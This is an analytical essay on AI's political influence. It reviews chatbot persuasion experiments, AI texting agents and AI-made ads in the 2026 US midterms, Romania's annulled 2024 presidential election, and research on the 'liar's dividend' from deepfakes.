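Chatbots and search summaries are likely to have influence in the positional sense. About 160 million American adults read AI search summaries. If a change to the summaries moved each reader's opinion by 0.1 points (an invented figure), the immediate total would be 16 million person-points. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI persuaders would need about 1.2 million conversations to match that. The summaries could have this effect without including arguments for any position.

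This calculation is generous, because those 160 million people ask different questions. An answer about a county commissioner may reach a few hundred readers, and a planted article can affect only the answers that draw on it. But a system prompt or a preference for certain sources can affect answers to a huge range of questions. The positional advantage therefore belongs mainly to the companies that run these systems, and much less to the propagandists and campaigns trying to influence them. It is also concentrated, since by Evertune's count 70% to 85% of the people asking about American parties or the midterms used ChatGPT.

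General capability helps a company win that audience, but it doesn't directly determine the quality of political answers. De la Fuente and colleagues tested default models from six major developers and found that the share of complete and accurate answers in English ranged from 61% for Meta's to 89% for OpenAI's. Search summaries did worse than chatbots in NPR's test, yet more Americans read them. They appear at the top of the page whether or not anyone asked for them, and Google's users can't turn them off.

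## Chatbots and AI-made advertising in elections, 2024 to 2026

Unlike a company that runs a popular chatbot, a political campaign has to find its audience. At first, campaigns used AI mainly to save money or attract publicity. According to The American Prospect's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025), the group Tech for Campaigns said AI cut its drafting time for fundraising appeals in the 2024 elections by a third. Jason Palmer, a little-known challenger to Joe Biden, won the Democratic primary in American Samoa after campaigning extensively with AI avatars.

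By the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, campaigns were using AI agents to text voters and spending heavily on AI-made advertisements. Experiments from the same period measured how much a chatbot can sway voters who agree to talk to it, but very few voters agree to this in a real campaign.

### Conversations about candidates in three countries

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Each chatbot argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the American experiment, participants first named the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them, and the chatbot built its case around that. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

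| Election | Participants | Opponents' shift towards the chatbot's candidate (points) | Effect on stated vote (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 3.9 for Harris, 2.3 for Trump | 3.1 for Harris, 2.2 for Trump |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | About 10 | 8.4 for Carney, 9.8 for Poilievre |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | About 10 | 9.5 for Trzaskowski, 6.3 for Nawrocki |

The third column uses a scale from 0, a complete preference for one candidate, to 100, a complete preference for the other. The American figures in that column come from conversations about policy, which were more persuasive than those about the candidates' characters. The last column compares people who talked to one chatbot with people who talked to its rival. It gives the difference in the share who said they would vote for a candidate if the election were held that day.

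The American experiment had no group that discussed a neutral topic, so these numbers aren't quite equivalent to the persuasive effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. The 3.9 points are the change from before the conversation to after it. The figures for stated votes come from a randomised comparison, but they combine the effects of two opposing chatbots. Measured from before to after, the pro-Harris chatbot raised her share of stated votes by 2.1 points, not 3.1.

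The American chatbots also raised how likely their own candidate's supporters said they were to vote, by 2.6 points on a 100-point scale for Trump supporters and 2.4 for Harris supporters. Most participants already said they were 100% likely to vote at the start, so there was little room for an increase. The researchers had also told the chatbots to discourage the other side's supporters from voting, but this had no measurable effect. In Canada, the chatbots didn't significantly raise supporters' intention to vote.

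Lin and colleagues surveyed the Americans again more than a month later and report that slightly over a third of the effect remained. They based this figure on how much of each person's change right after the conversation was still there at the follow-up. If the 16% who didn't return had all gone back to their original view, about a quarter would remain. A more direct test compares people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot with people who had talked to the pro-Trump one. By that test, 26% of the effect on candidate preference remained, and the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

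The first method can also show persistence where there is none. If someone's first answer was careless, both later answers will probably be closer to that person's real view, so both will differ from the first in the same direction even if the conversation had no lasting effect. Lin and colleagues adjusted for people's first answers, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A quarter is a reasonable estimate of how much of the effect lasted, but the true figure could be zero.

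### How accurate the chatbots were

The researchers had another AI model with web access score the accuracy of the chatbots' statements from 0 to 100. In the American experiment, statements in favour of Trump scored 22.5 points lower than those in favour of Harris. The pro-Trump replies were also less accurate when 12 other models wrote opening replies to the same participants. In Canada and Poland, the chatbot for the more right-wing candidate was again less accurate, though by only about 3 and 6 points in the standard versions. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who reviewed the paper, attribute such gaps to imbalances in what the models "know".

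The scoring model agreed well with professional fact-checkers on a separate set of 207 articles, and a panel with similar numbers of Democrats and Republicans generally endorsed its verdicts. But the model lowers scores for one-sidedness as well as falsehood, so a low score doesn't always mean that a chatbot made something up. For example, it gave 0 out of 100 to a passage praising Harris's transparency, largely because the passage was subjective and biased.

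Inaccuracy doesn't seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. The pro-Trump chatbot was less accurate and no more persuasive, although in the British study of 19 models the more persuasive ones tended to be less accurate. Using facts did seem to help. In Canada and Poland, researchers told some chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. In one trial this cut their persuasiveness by about half, according to Myers and Rosenbluth (2025), in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*. The instructions also banned rationality and critical thinking, so part of the drop may have come from the chatbots arguing badly in general.

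In Poland, a chatbot that didn't tailor its arguments to the individual was about as persuasive as one that did. If this holds elsewhere, a campaign could do nearly as well with a good set of facts as with detailed files on each voter.

### The gap between saying and voting

Nobody knows whether any of these participants voted differently. According to the peer-review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the researchers debriefed participants before the election to avoid affecting the result. This was the right decision, but it means the only evidence is what participants said in a survey. Those answers may not predict votes. In Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments, the conversations that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that got the most signatures.

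The participants had also agreed to take part. Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher at George Washington University who wasn't involved in the study, told Myers and Rosenbluth that outside an experiment it would be "very hard to persuade people even to engage with these chatbots". Lin and colleagues found larger effects among people who trusted AI more, who are probably also more willing to talk to it. A campaign might therefore first reach people who are easier to persuade, but the results wouldn't apply to everyone on its list.

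### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

Myers and Rosenbluth report that a brief conversation with a chatbot was about four times as persuasive as television advertisements from recent presidential elections. They took the advertisements' effects from earlier experiments, which used different participants and different surveys. But in their reply to the journal's reviewers, Lin and colleagues wrote that their effects were "not that much larger" than those of traditional advertisements, particularly in the American election.

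Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, made a fairer comparison by testing campaign videos and chatbots in the same survey. In August 2025 they randomly assigned Americans to watch a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds, talk to one of four chatbots, or watch something unrelated to politics. The video and the chatbots argued that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. The video raised the share of people who supported this by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots by 20.3.

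The chatbots also argued against a $15 minimum wage and increased opposition by 13.6 points. The researchers had planned to test a video on this issue too, but a technical fault left the screen blank. They instead used an estimate from their earlier study, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants, which put the video's effect at 5.9 points. The chatbots' lead over the video is therefore much less certain on the minimum wage than on tuition.

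These effects can't be compared directly with the much smaller 3.9 points in the American election, because the studies measured persuasion differently. Chen, Kalla and Le counted anyone who moved from neutral to mild support as a full convert, whereas on Lin and colleagues' scale the same person might have moved only a few points. In-state tuition is also a topic on which few people have strong views. In the median chatbot conversation, the participant received 614 words and typed 68, which takes considerably longer than watching a short video, so the video may have been more persuasive per minute.

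The ranking of models is evidence about whether generally more capable models are more persuasive. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect on both issues, at 22.4 points on tuition and 15.9 on the other. Grok 4 came last on tuition with 18.8 points, although its developer, xAI, had reported that it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a difficult test of expert knowledge. In a second experiment that November, with 6,157 participants and mostly newer models, Claude again did best and Grok worst.

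Chen, Kalla and Le nevertheless conclude that gains in general capability are making models more persuasive. Their evidence is that the 2025 models beat the advertisement, while an older Claude model in their previous study had not. This is plausible, but it relies on comparing two separate studies. In the August experiment, the ranking of Grok and GPT-4.1 reversed between the two issues, and four models are too few to show whether persuasiveness rises or falls with test scores.

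Telling GPT-4.1 to rely on information cut its average effect from 17.1 points to 12.7, while the same instruction made little difference to the other three models. A campaign that copied the best strategy from one model to another could make its chatbot less persuasive.

Greater persuasiveness might make chatbots cheaper per voter persuaded. But in their 2025 cost study, Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots probably weren't yet a substantial threat to democracy, because exposing large numbers of people to them was so hard. The newer models' advantage over the videos, roughly 1.5 to 2.3 times, doesn't remove that obstacle. It is also small compared with the uncertainty in the 2025 estimates about how much of an advertisement's effect survives outside a survey.

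### Texting voters with AI agents

Campaigns in the 2026 midterms tried to solve the exposure problem by sending text messages. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how a campaign supplies speeches, press releases and policy pages, and a vendor sets up an AI agent that is supposed to discuss only this material. This restriction should reduce errors such as the wrong voting deadlines that general chatbots sometimes give. The agent texts each voter first and continues only if the voter replies. One firm, Vector Political, uses a second bot to check each answer before sending it.

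The agents also collect information about voters. Software from the vendor Convos.ai rates each voter from 0, for someone who despises the candidate, to 100, for someone ready to work for the campaign. Staff can use the ratings to decide whom to contact again. This information may be more useful to many campaigns than persuasion, since much of canvassers' work is finding supporters and getting them to vote. Most states don't require campaigns to tell voters that they are texting with AI, though some campaigns do anyway.

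Vector Political, which works for Democrats, said it had sent over 3 million messages during the campaign and held over 35,000 conversations. We can combine these figures with Lin and colleagues' largest American effect to get a rough idea of the influence per message:

35,000 ÷ 3,000,000 = about 1.2 conversations per 100 messages

0.012 × 3.9 points = about 0.05 points per message

The unrounded result is just under 0.05, about an eightieth of the effect of one conversation in the experiment, because almost nobody replies.

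The calculation's main assumption is that a text exchange with a stranger's campaign has the same effect as a conversation in a paid survey. It may well have less, because people can stop replying at any point. Vector's Marty Santalucia says that 10% to 20% of those who reply stay for at least an hour, much longer than the median of six minutes in Lin and colleagues' American experiment. Those long conversations could have larger effects, but the figure comes from someone selling the service, and people who text occasionally over an hour aren't paying attention the whole time.

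The calculation also treats each message as if it went to a different person. If the firm sent each voter three messages, it contacted 1 million people, and the average effect per person would be about 0.14 points. The people who reply aren't typical either. The 3.9 points applied to Trump supporters who discussed policy with a pro-Harris chatbot, whereas a Democratic campaign's texts may get most of their replies from Democrats, whose support for its candidate can't rise as much. The calculation also ignores any irritation among the 99% who didn't respond, and the fact that the effect fades, perhaps to a quarter of its original size after a month.

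If each conversation raised the chance of a vote for the candidate by 2.1 percentage points, as the pro-Harris chatbot did with stated votes, 35,000 conversations would produce about 735 extra votes, spread over all the firm's clients. An effect of 10 points, as in Canada and Poland, would produce 3,500.

The numbers for a single campaign are much smaller. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people had a back-and-forth conversation with his agent. Under the same assumptions, he would gain about eight votes, or 40 with the larger effect. A conversation with the agent could also lead to a call from Parsi, who phoned people the software had rated as strongly opposed to him. The calculation leaves out any effect of those calls.

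A firm like Vector could test whether its persuasive conversations affect turnout. After voters replied, it could randomly give half of them the persuasive conversation and the other half a neutral one, then check public records of who voted. It couldn't measure the effect on vote choice this way, because the records don't show whom people voted for. By a standard calculation, detecting a difference of two percentage points in turnout would take about 20,000 conversations if half of the people voted. Vector had more than that in one election season.

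### AI-made advertising in the 2026 midterms

Spending on AI-made advertisements grew quickly during 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, put it at no less than $19.7 million by late May (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, 2026) and nearly $80 million in early September (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). CNA reports that by the last weekend before the election, the project had identified close to 300 such advertisements and over $187 million in spending, compared with about $50,000 in 2024.

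The researchers find these advertisements through news reports, AI disclaimers and their own viewing, so they miss some. In mid-October only 27% of those they had identified carried a disclaimer, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026). The count includes deepfakes of real politicians, such as one of a Republican Senate candidate from Louisiana driving a school bus full of undocumented immigrants. It also includes advertisements that used AI only to improve the picture, the researchers write in Salon's *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026). All the spending on an advertisement with a retouched background counts towards the $187 million, even if the retouching didn't change how viewers reacted.

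More than 90% of the spending supported Republicans, many of whom lost. In Michigan, supporters of the Republican Mike Rogers used an AI-made ad that showed his opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11", but El-Sayed won. In Texas, Ken Paxton's campaign released an AI-generated video of James Talarico defacing a Bible with a crayon, but Talarico won. These results fit the conclusion in the title of NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*.

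The election results don't support that conclusion, because nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without the advertisements. Suppose a candidate lost with 47% of the vote (an invented figure). The advertisements could have raised that share from 46%, lowered it from 48% or had no effect.

Comparing candidates who used AI with candidates who didn't is hardly better, because the first group was almost entirely Republican and Republicans had a bad year for other reasons. The president's approval was low and voters were worried about the cost of living, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026). Pro-Republican advertisers outspent their rivals in Senate races by $267 million to $196 million in the two weeks to 11 October, according to the project's *2026 elections* (2026). Most of that money presumably bought ordinary advertisements.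 The Republican losses don't show that those advertisements had no effect, so they don't show that AI-made ones had none either.

Judging AI advertisements by election results would also lead to contradictions. An AI-made advertisement supporting Paxton in the Republican primary showed his rival, Senator John Cornyn, dancing with a Democratic congresswoman. Paxton won the primary, which by this standard would prove that AI advertisements work, but he then lost the general election, which would prove that they fail.

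AI-made advertisements were also a small part of what voters saw. The $80 million identified by early September was under 3% of the almost $3 billion that campaigns and groups had spent on political advertising by 9 August. But spending is a poor guide to how many people saw the advertisements, because several of Paxton's deepfakes got a lot of free news coverage.

NHPR's evidence is mainly the opinions of strategists and a few voters. Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, thinks many of the advertisements were too absurd to persuade anyone. Ryan Leverenz, a programmer in Dallas, said he takes an AI advertisement as a sign that the campaign doesn't care about its work. He remembered the ones he saw as clearly fake, but couldn't recall any details. These are plausible reasons for a weak effect or even a backlash. But people are poor judges of what influences them, and someone who forgets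 an advertisement may still have picked up a vague dislike of its target. In a poll that NHPR cites, 61% of Americans were concerned that deepfakes had affected the election, but this doesn't show whether they had.

AI advertisements may help campaigns without being more persuasive, because they can be cheaper to make. Fred Davis, who makes political advertisements, said that a scene that once cost $2 million to film now costs $200,000 to generate, IBTimes UK reports. An AI-made advertisement should therefore be compared with whatever the campaign would otherwise have bought. If the two are equally persuasive, the benefit is the money saved, which is limited because the campaign still has to pay to show the advertisement. Researchers could measure any difference in persuasiveness by showing AI-made and filmed versions of the same message in randomly chosen television markets, and neither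 version in others.

### Local contests and primaries

Chatbots are likely to have larger effects where voters know less. In the week before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues had 501 people in Massachusetts talk to a chatbot about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Support moved by roughly 10 to 23 points, depending on people's initial views, which was several times as much as in the conversations about Harris and Trump. The researchers suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump in particular that a few more facts made little difference. Across their experiments, people who were less involved in politics also changed their minds more.

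Party loyalty can't decide a primary, because the candidates usually belong to the same party. Local races get less news coverage that could contradict a false claim. Forty extra votes could also decide a town council seat, though they wouldn't have mattered much to Parsi in a congressional race.

Lack of information can't be the whole reason for the difference, because chatbots moved opponents by about 10 points in Canada and Poland, where the national elections had heavy news coverage. The strength of American party divisions may be part of the reason. If so, chatbots might have large effects in some prominent elections abroad, and in American primaries even when the candidates are well known.

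Weakly held opinions are also easier for everyone else to change. In Chen, Kalla and Le's experiment, a short video raised support for in-state tuition by 13.5 points, so ordinary advertising is also more effective in low-information contests. A voter who moves 15 points after one conversation may move back after talking to a neighbour. Lin and colleagues' follow-up covered the presidential candidates, so it doesn't show how long larger shifts on local questions last.

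The voters who know least about a local race may also be the least willing to text a campaign about it. A campaign could test this by having the same agent text random samples of voters in a primary and a general election, then comparing reply rates and effects on turnout.

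## Romania's annulled presidential election

In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election, largely because of a campaign on TikTok. No study has shown how many votes the campaign changed. The fake accounts and AI-made advertisements in the American midterms had no comparable consequence.

### From a surprise win to an annulment

Călin Georgescu, an ultranationalist running as an independent, won the first round on 24 November 2024 with 22.94% of the vote. A poll a few days earlier had given him 8.1%. Elena Lasconi came second and was due to face him in a run-off on 8 December. The prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, missed the run-off by 2,740 votes.

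After losing candidates challenged the result, the Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified notes from the intelligence services and the Interior Ministry about the campaign. On 6 December the court, acting on its own initiative, unanimously annulled the whole election. Romanians abroad were already voting in the run-off, according to International IDEA's *Constitutional Court annuls presidential election* (2024).

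### The accounts and the payments

There is good evidence that fake accounts promoted Georgescu. A declassified note from the Romanian Intelligence Service (2024) described a network of 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote. The service stressed that the accounts shared no technical resources. The lack of shared resources could be a sign of careful concealment, but it also leaves less of the usual evidence that one operator ran the accounts.

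TikTok's own findings are more convincing, because the company can see what each account does. It reported that between September and December 2024 it removed six covert networks aimed at Romanians. According to InfoRadar (2025), they supported several presidential candidates, Georgescu in particular. TikTok didn't remove the largest network until December, after the first round. Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) reports that this network had 27,217 accounts, worked through a seller of fake engagement, and posted many comments promoting Georgescu and the far-right party AUR. It may be the network that the intelligence service described, but their similar size doesn't prove it.

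Real supporters were organising too. *Zero evidence* (2025), a Brussels Signal opinion piece, notes that the declassified documents list 1,088 users of a "coordination" group on the messaging app Telegram, and argues that every campaign has such groups. That is a fair objection to treating all coordination as fraud, but it doesn't explain 27,217 fake accounts.

The intelligence service said that Bogdan Peșchir, who owns an IT company, had financed the promotion with more than one million euros through a TikTok account called "bogpr". TikTok confirmed his identity, but confirmed only $381,000 in payments from him to TikTok users, made in the month before the vote (Agerpres, 2024). The larger figure may cover a longer period. Romania's tax authority also said that several influencers had received money to spread messages supporting Georgescu, according to Romania Insider's *Romanian tax authorities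 investigating far-right politician Călin Georgescu and influencers* (2024). Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. The payments make that declaration suspicious, but they aren't enough to show that he knew about them.

### A campaign paid for by a rival party

The Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs described another operation in its declassified note. Influencers on about 130 TikTok accounts followed a script about the qualities a president should have, using hashtags such as "balance and verticality". Most didn't mark their videos as paid.

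In December 2024 the investigative site Snoop.ro reported that the National Liberal Party (PNL), whose own candidate finished fifth, had paid for this campaign. The agency Kensington Communication picked the influencers for the party, and some of them wrote Georgescu's name in the comments, according to Euronews (2024).

Kensington acknowledges running a campaign for the PNL but denies promoting Georgescu. It says its hashtag was "balance and sincerity", and that someone changed it, without Kensington's involvement, on FameUp, the platform it used to reach influencers (Spotmedia's *The company that carried out PNL's TikTok campaigns denies promoting Călin Georgescu*). Snoop.ro relied on a confidential source for the tax authority's findings. It is fairly well established that PNL money paid for videos that ended up helping a rival, but not that anyone in the party intended this.

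The PNL's campaign got 2.4 million views. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024) puts Georgescu's total views on TikTok at 1.4 billion, almost 600 times as many. The two counts may cover different periods, and bots may have produced some of the views. Even so, the campaign was probably a small part of Georgescu's exposure.

### The evidence for Russian direction

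According to OSW (2024), a Polish research institute, the intelligence services argued that the campaign's reach and coordination suggested a "state actor", and pointed to Russia without naming it. The declassified documents also described large cyberattacks on the institutions running the election, allegedly by Russian hackers. *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential Election*, from PISM, another Polish institute, treats the case as proof that Russia is able and willing to interfere in Western elections.

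The public evidence doesn't establish that Russia ran the TikTok campaign. The campaign's reach and coordination are weak evidence of state involvement because anyone can buy fake comments. The cyberattacks, if they were Russian, show hostile interest in the election but not who controlled the TikTok accounts. The intelligence services may have better evidence that they haven't published, so Russian involvement remains plausible.

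bne IntelliNews' *Romanian liberals orchestrated Georgescu campaign funding, investigation reveals* calls a protest vote against the established parties the more obvious explanation for the result. This explanation is compatible with foreign help, since a covert campaign would work best for a candidate whom angry voters were already inclined to like.

### Recommendation software, not generative AI

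The court referred to the use of "artificial intelligence", but *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (Dobrescu, 2025), a detailed summary of the ruling, mentions no particular AI tool. The documented methods didn't need generative AI. Influencers read from a script, a businessman paid TikTok users, and fake accounts posted comments. A language model may have written those comments, but there is no public evidence of it.

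TikTok's recommender system played a part. The intelligence service said the campaign had used both recommendation algorithms and paid promotion. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025), a paper on researchers' access to platform data, reports preliminary evidence that fake engagement triggered TikTok's search recommendations. The operators only had to supply the engagement signals that the system uses to rank content, which they could do without controlling the software or understanding it well.

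Nobody outside TikTok can say how much of Georgescu's audience came from fake engagement. His videos may have been popular enough for the feed to promote them anyway. TikTok could estimate the difference by rerunning its ranking software on records from November 2024 with the fake engagement removed.

### How many votes would have mattered

By a simple calculation from the official results, Georgescu would have missed the run-off with about 233,000 fewer votes (11% of his total) if those votes had been split between Lasconi and Ciolacu in the way most harmful to him. If neither of them had gained any of his lost votes, he would have missed it with about 351,000 fewer (17%).

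A much smaller effect could have changed who Georgescu faced in the run-off. If the campaign took at least 2,741 more votes from Ciolacu than from Lasconi, or 0.03% of the votes cast, it put her in the run-off instead of him. The TikTok campaign could plausibly have done this, but so could rain in cities that favoured Ciolacu.

Georgescu's support seems to have risen sharply late in the campaign, after the accounts became active, but this doesn't settle the question either, because polls may also have missed voters who already supported him.

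### The court's reasoning and its critics

The court based its power to annul the election on its constitutional duty to ensure that presidential elections follow the proper procedure. According to the European Court of Human Rights' summary in *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025), the Romanian court argued that voters have a right to form their opinions from accurate information. It said that platforms' algorithms had aggressively promoted one candidate, whose material lacked the labels that Romanian law requires on election advertising, and that his hidden use of digital technology had put the other candidates at a disadvantage. It also said that he had declared no campaign spending, which contradicted the intelligence notes and breached the principle that campaign funding must be transparent.

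The day after the ruling, Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn’t* (2024) called it "extreme and deeply concerning". The court had reversed its own decision within four days, without being asked to reopen the case.

The Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) sets out standards that others can use to judge the Romanian case. The Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, avoided judging the case itself.

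A court should annul an election on its own initiative only in exceptional circumstances and with a clear legal basis, if at all. The commission notes that the court didn't mention Romania's law on how candidates can apply to have a presidential election annulled.

The commission says the irregularities must raise "genuine and objective doubts" about the result. It doesn't require proof that they changed the result, because it considers that standard too high. A court that acts on its own initiative must also explain why it is convinced that the irregularities may have affected the result. The commission lists Romania among the countries that appear to set a stricter test, under which the irregularities must be more likely than not to have had an effect. The summaries of the ruling describe how the campaign could have misled voters but give no estimate of how many it affected.

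The commission also finds it hard to see how the content of candidates' messages could justify an annulment, because candidates have freedom of expression, but it accepts that serious violations of the rules on campaign finance and transparency could. Success on social media is not itself a violation, and a judge has to consider whether online support is really part of the candidate's campaign. By these standards, the undeclared spending was the court's best argument, and its argument about algorithmic promotion was much weaker.

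The commission thinks classified intelligence must not be the only basis for annulling an election, because the public can't check it. The court didn't clearly break this rule, since Iohannis had published the intelligence notes before the ruling, but publishing an intelligence service's conclusions doesn't let outsiders verify them. The commission also thinks affected candidates must be able to respond, and Georgescu complained that he had no chance to refute the accusations.

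*Venice Commission*, an analysis by the Romanian human rights group APADOR-CH, concludes that the annulment violated several democratic standards. This is a reasonable application of the commission's report, but the commission itself didn't reach that conclusion.

The European Court of Human Rights also left open whether the annulment was justified. In a decision published in March 2025, it rejected Georgescu's complaint because the right to free elections that he relied on covers the choice of a legislature, and Romania's president isn't part of one.

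### The rerun and the criminal cases

On 9 March 2025 Romania's electoral bureau rejected Georgescu's candidacy for the new election (European Pravda's *ЕС отметил сотрудничество TikTok в расследовании относительно выборов в Румынии 2024 года* (2026)). George Simion, the leader of AUR, won the first round on 4 May but lost the run-off on 18 May to Nicușor Dan, an independent, by 46.4% to 53.6%.

Fake support continued after the annulment. EPDE's *The inauthentic network industry on TikTok* (2025), a report from election observers, describes an "explosion" of disguised content favouring certain candidates. It argues that to succeed on TikTok, a politician now needs a network of accounts to amplify every message.

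Prosecutors have charged Georgescu with complicity in an attempt against the constitutional order and with spreading false information. They allege that on 7 December 2024, the day after the annulment, he met the mercenary Horațiu Potra to discuss turning peaceful protests violent. That night police stopped seven cars carrying Potra and others towards Bucharest and found weapons. The High Court cleared the way for a trial of 22 defendants in August 2026, according to Mediafax's *The trial of Călin Georgescu and Horațiu Potra begins*. On 3 September the court released Potra from house arrest but kept him under judicial supervision (Popescu, 2026, *Romanian court lifts house arrest for mercenary Horațiu Potra*).

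Știrile ProTV's *Înalta Curte ar putea decide astăzi dacă începe judecata* (2026) reports that Georgescu faces a separate trial for allegedly promoting Romania's interwar fascist movement and people guilty of war crimes. Neither case is about the TikTok campaign, so a conviction wouldn't show that the annulment was justified.

### The European Commission's case against TikTok

The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok on 17 December 2024 under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. It is investigating whether TikTok properly assessed and reduced the risks its recommender system poses to elections, including coordinated manipulation by fake accounts. It is also examining TikTok's policies on political advertising and whether the company took account of regional and linguistic features of national elections. The DSA sets no deadline for a decision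 (Society for Computers & Law, *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*, 2024).

In February 2026 a Commission spokesman called TikTok "extremely cooperative". In October, almost two years after the case began, another said the investigation was still under way and now drew on evidence from later European elections (Gândul's *TikTok riscă o amendă uriașă după alegerile prezidențiale din România*). If the Commission finds a violation, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

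On 6 November 2026 the Commission announced preliminary findings that TikTok's main feed can draw users into harmful spirals of similar videos. The findings concern mental health, not the Romanian election. But one proposed remedy, to stop using watch time to recommend videos, would also change how the feed selects political videos, according to Ora de Sibiu's *Comisia Europeană acuză TikTok că feedul For You afectează sănătatea mintală* (2026).

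In the election case, the Commission has to decide whether TikTok managed a risk properly, which it can do without determining whether the campaign affected the vote. A finding against the company therefore wouldn't show that the campaign changed the result.

### Whether the annulment protected the election

Supporters of the annulment can argue that campaign rules are useless if a candidate who breaks them keeps the benefit, and that a fine after the inauguration wouldn't have restored a fair contest. The Venice Commission accepts that extreme violations may require an annulment, and that a court can consider the uncertainty a foreign attack creates. Romania held a new election within six months, and the losing side didn't take power by force.

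On the other side, the court discarded more than nine million votes because of a campaign that at most influenced some voters. The authorities then excluded the candidate who had come first. Tens of thousands of people protested. People who already believed the establishment would never let an outsider win now had a strong example, and the government couldn't show them how many votes the campaign had changed.

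The rerun doesn't show which side is right, because the candidates were different. Turnout rose slightly in the first round, from 52.6% to 53.2%, and reached 64.7% in the run-off, so Romanians didn't give up on voting. But turnout is a poor measure of trust, since people also vote out of anger at the authorities. Surveys that asked the same people about the court and the electoral system before and after the annulment would be much better evidence of trust.

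The Venice Commission's test is whether annulling an election does less harm than accepting a flawed result. On the public evidence, the case for annulment is weak. The undeclared money and fake accounts justified a serious investigation, but the court hadn't shown that they probably changed the outcome, and it acted after voting in the run-off had begun.

Earlier action would have been less disruptive. Slovakia, Luxembourg, Slovenia, Austria and Ireland asked for meetings with the large platforms before their 2024 elections. Romania asked on 26 November, two days after the first round, according to Lefterescu's *România a cerut târziu reuniune cu giganții IT, prin intermediul CE* (2026). A meeting might not have exposed the fake accounts, but TikTok could have removed them before the vote without cancelling anyone's ballot.

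## How influence could weaken institutions

Influence destabilises institutions when it stops them from working. A campaign can change many people's opinions without doing this damage, and parties, newspapers and advertisers try to change opinions all the time. An observer could check for such damage in four ways.

| Condition | What an observer could measure |
|---|---|
| Losers accept election results | Concessions, attempts to hold power by force, losing voters' trust in the count |
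| Officials can tell real public input from fake | The share of planted test messages that an agency catches |
| Courts and the press can establish facts | How many people accept a well-documented fact, and how long a court takes to authenticate a recording |
| The public can hold decision-makers to account | Whether a proven scandal costs a politician support, and whether officials can explain their decisions |

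By this definition, a misleading advertisement that wins a few thousand votes isn't destabilising by itself. Influence can also be destabilising without changing any votes, since Romania's court annulled an election because of a campaign whose effect nobody had measured.

AI could undermine these conditions by leading people to doubt real evidence, flooding institutions with fake public input, giving a few actors control over persuasive models, and making officials dependent on its advice.

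### Doubt about real evidence

Once people know that AI can produce convincing fakes, a politician caught on tape can claim that the tape is fake. Some voters believe the claim or become unsure, so the politician loses less support. If this happens often enough, scandals no longer restrain anyone and the press can't establish what happened. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the politician's gain the "liar's dividend". The Brennan Center explains that, under their theory, the lie becomes more believable as the public learns more about deepfakes (fake recordings made with AI). Warning people about deepfakes could therefore make these false denials more effective.

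Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested this in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which a politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. In most of the experiments, some participants then saw an invented statement in which the politician called the story fake, while others saw no response. One version of the statement stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

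When people had read about the scandal, both versions raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations. In the first experiment, the share who said they wouldn't support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even people from the other party became more supportive. In the last experiment, 44% of those who saw no response believed the politician had really made the remark, compared with about 36% of those who saw a false claim in response.

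Video was much harder to dismiss. Calling a video a deepfake helped in only one of four tests, by 0.14 standard deviations. That test took place in November 2022, when far more participants had heard of deepfakes than in the first experiment in February 2021. People may therefore be starting to trust video less, but the test also came just after an election, when they may have been readier to defend their own side. Realistic AI video has become far easier to make since then, so these results are a poor guide to how people would react now.

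The argument is weakest on AI's contribution. In one experiment, politicians who called the story misinformation did only 0.06 standard deviations better than those who simply denied it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Politicians denied true stories long before deepfakes existed. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that today's liars may gain no more than earlier ones did, but add that simple denials may also work better now.

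They also found no drop in trust in the media after false claims, compared with silence. This is mildly reassuring, but each participant saw only one or two such claims, and no more than a third of people in the comparison groups trusted the media to begin with. In another experiment, Schiff and colleagues found that fact-checking can eliminate the politician's gain. The defence against doubt therefore depends on people believing the press, and widespread doubt would weaken that belief.

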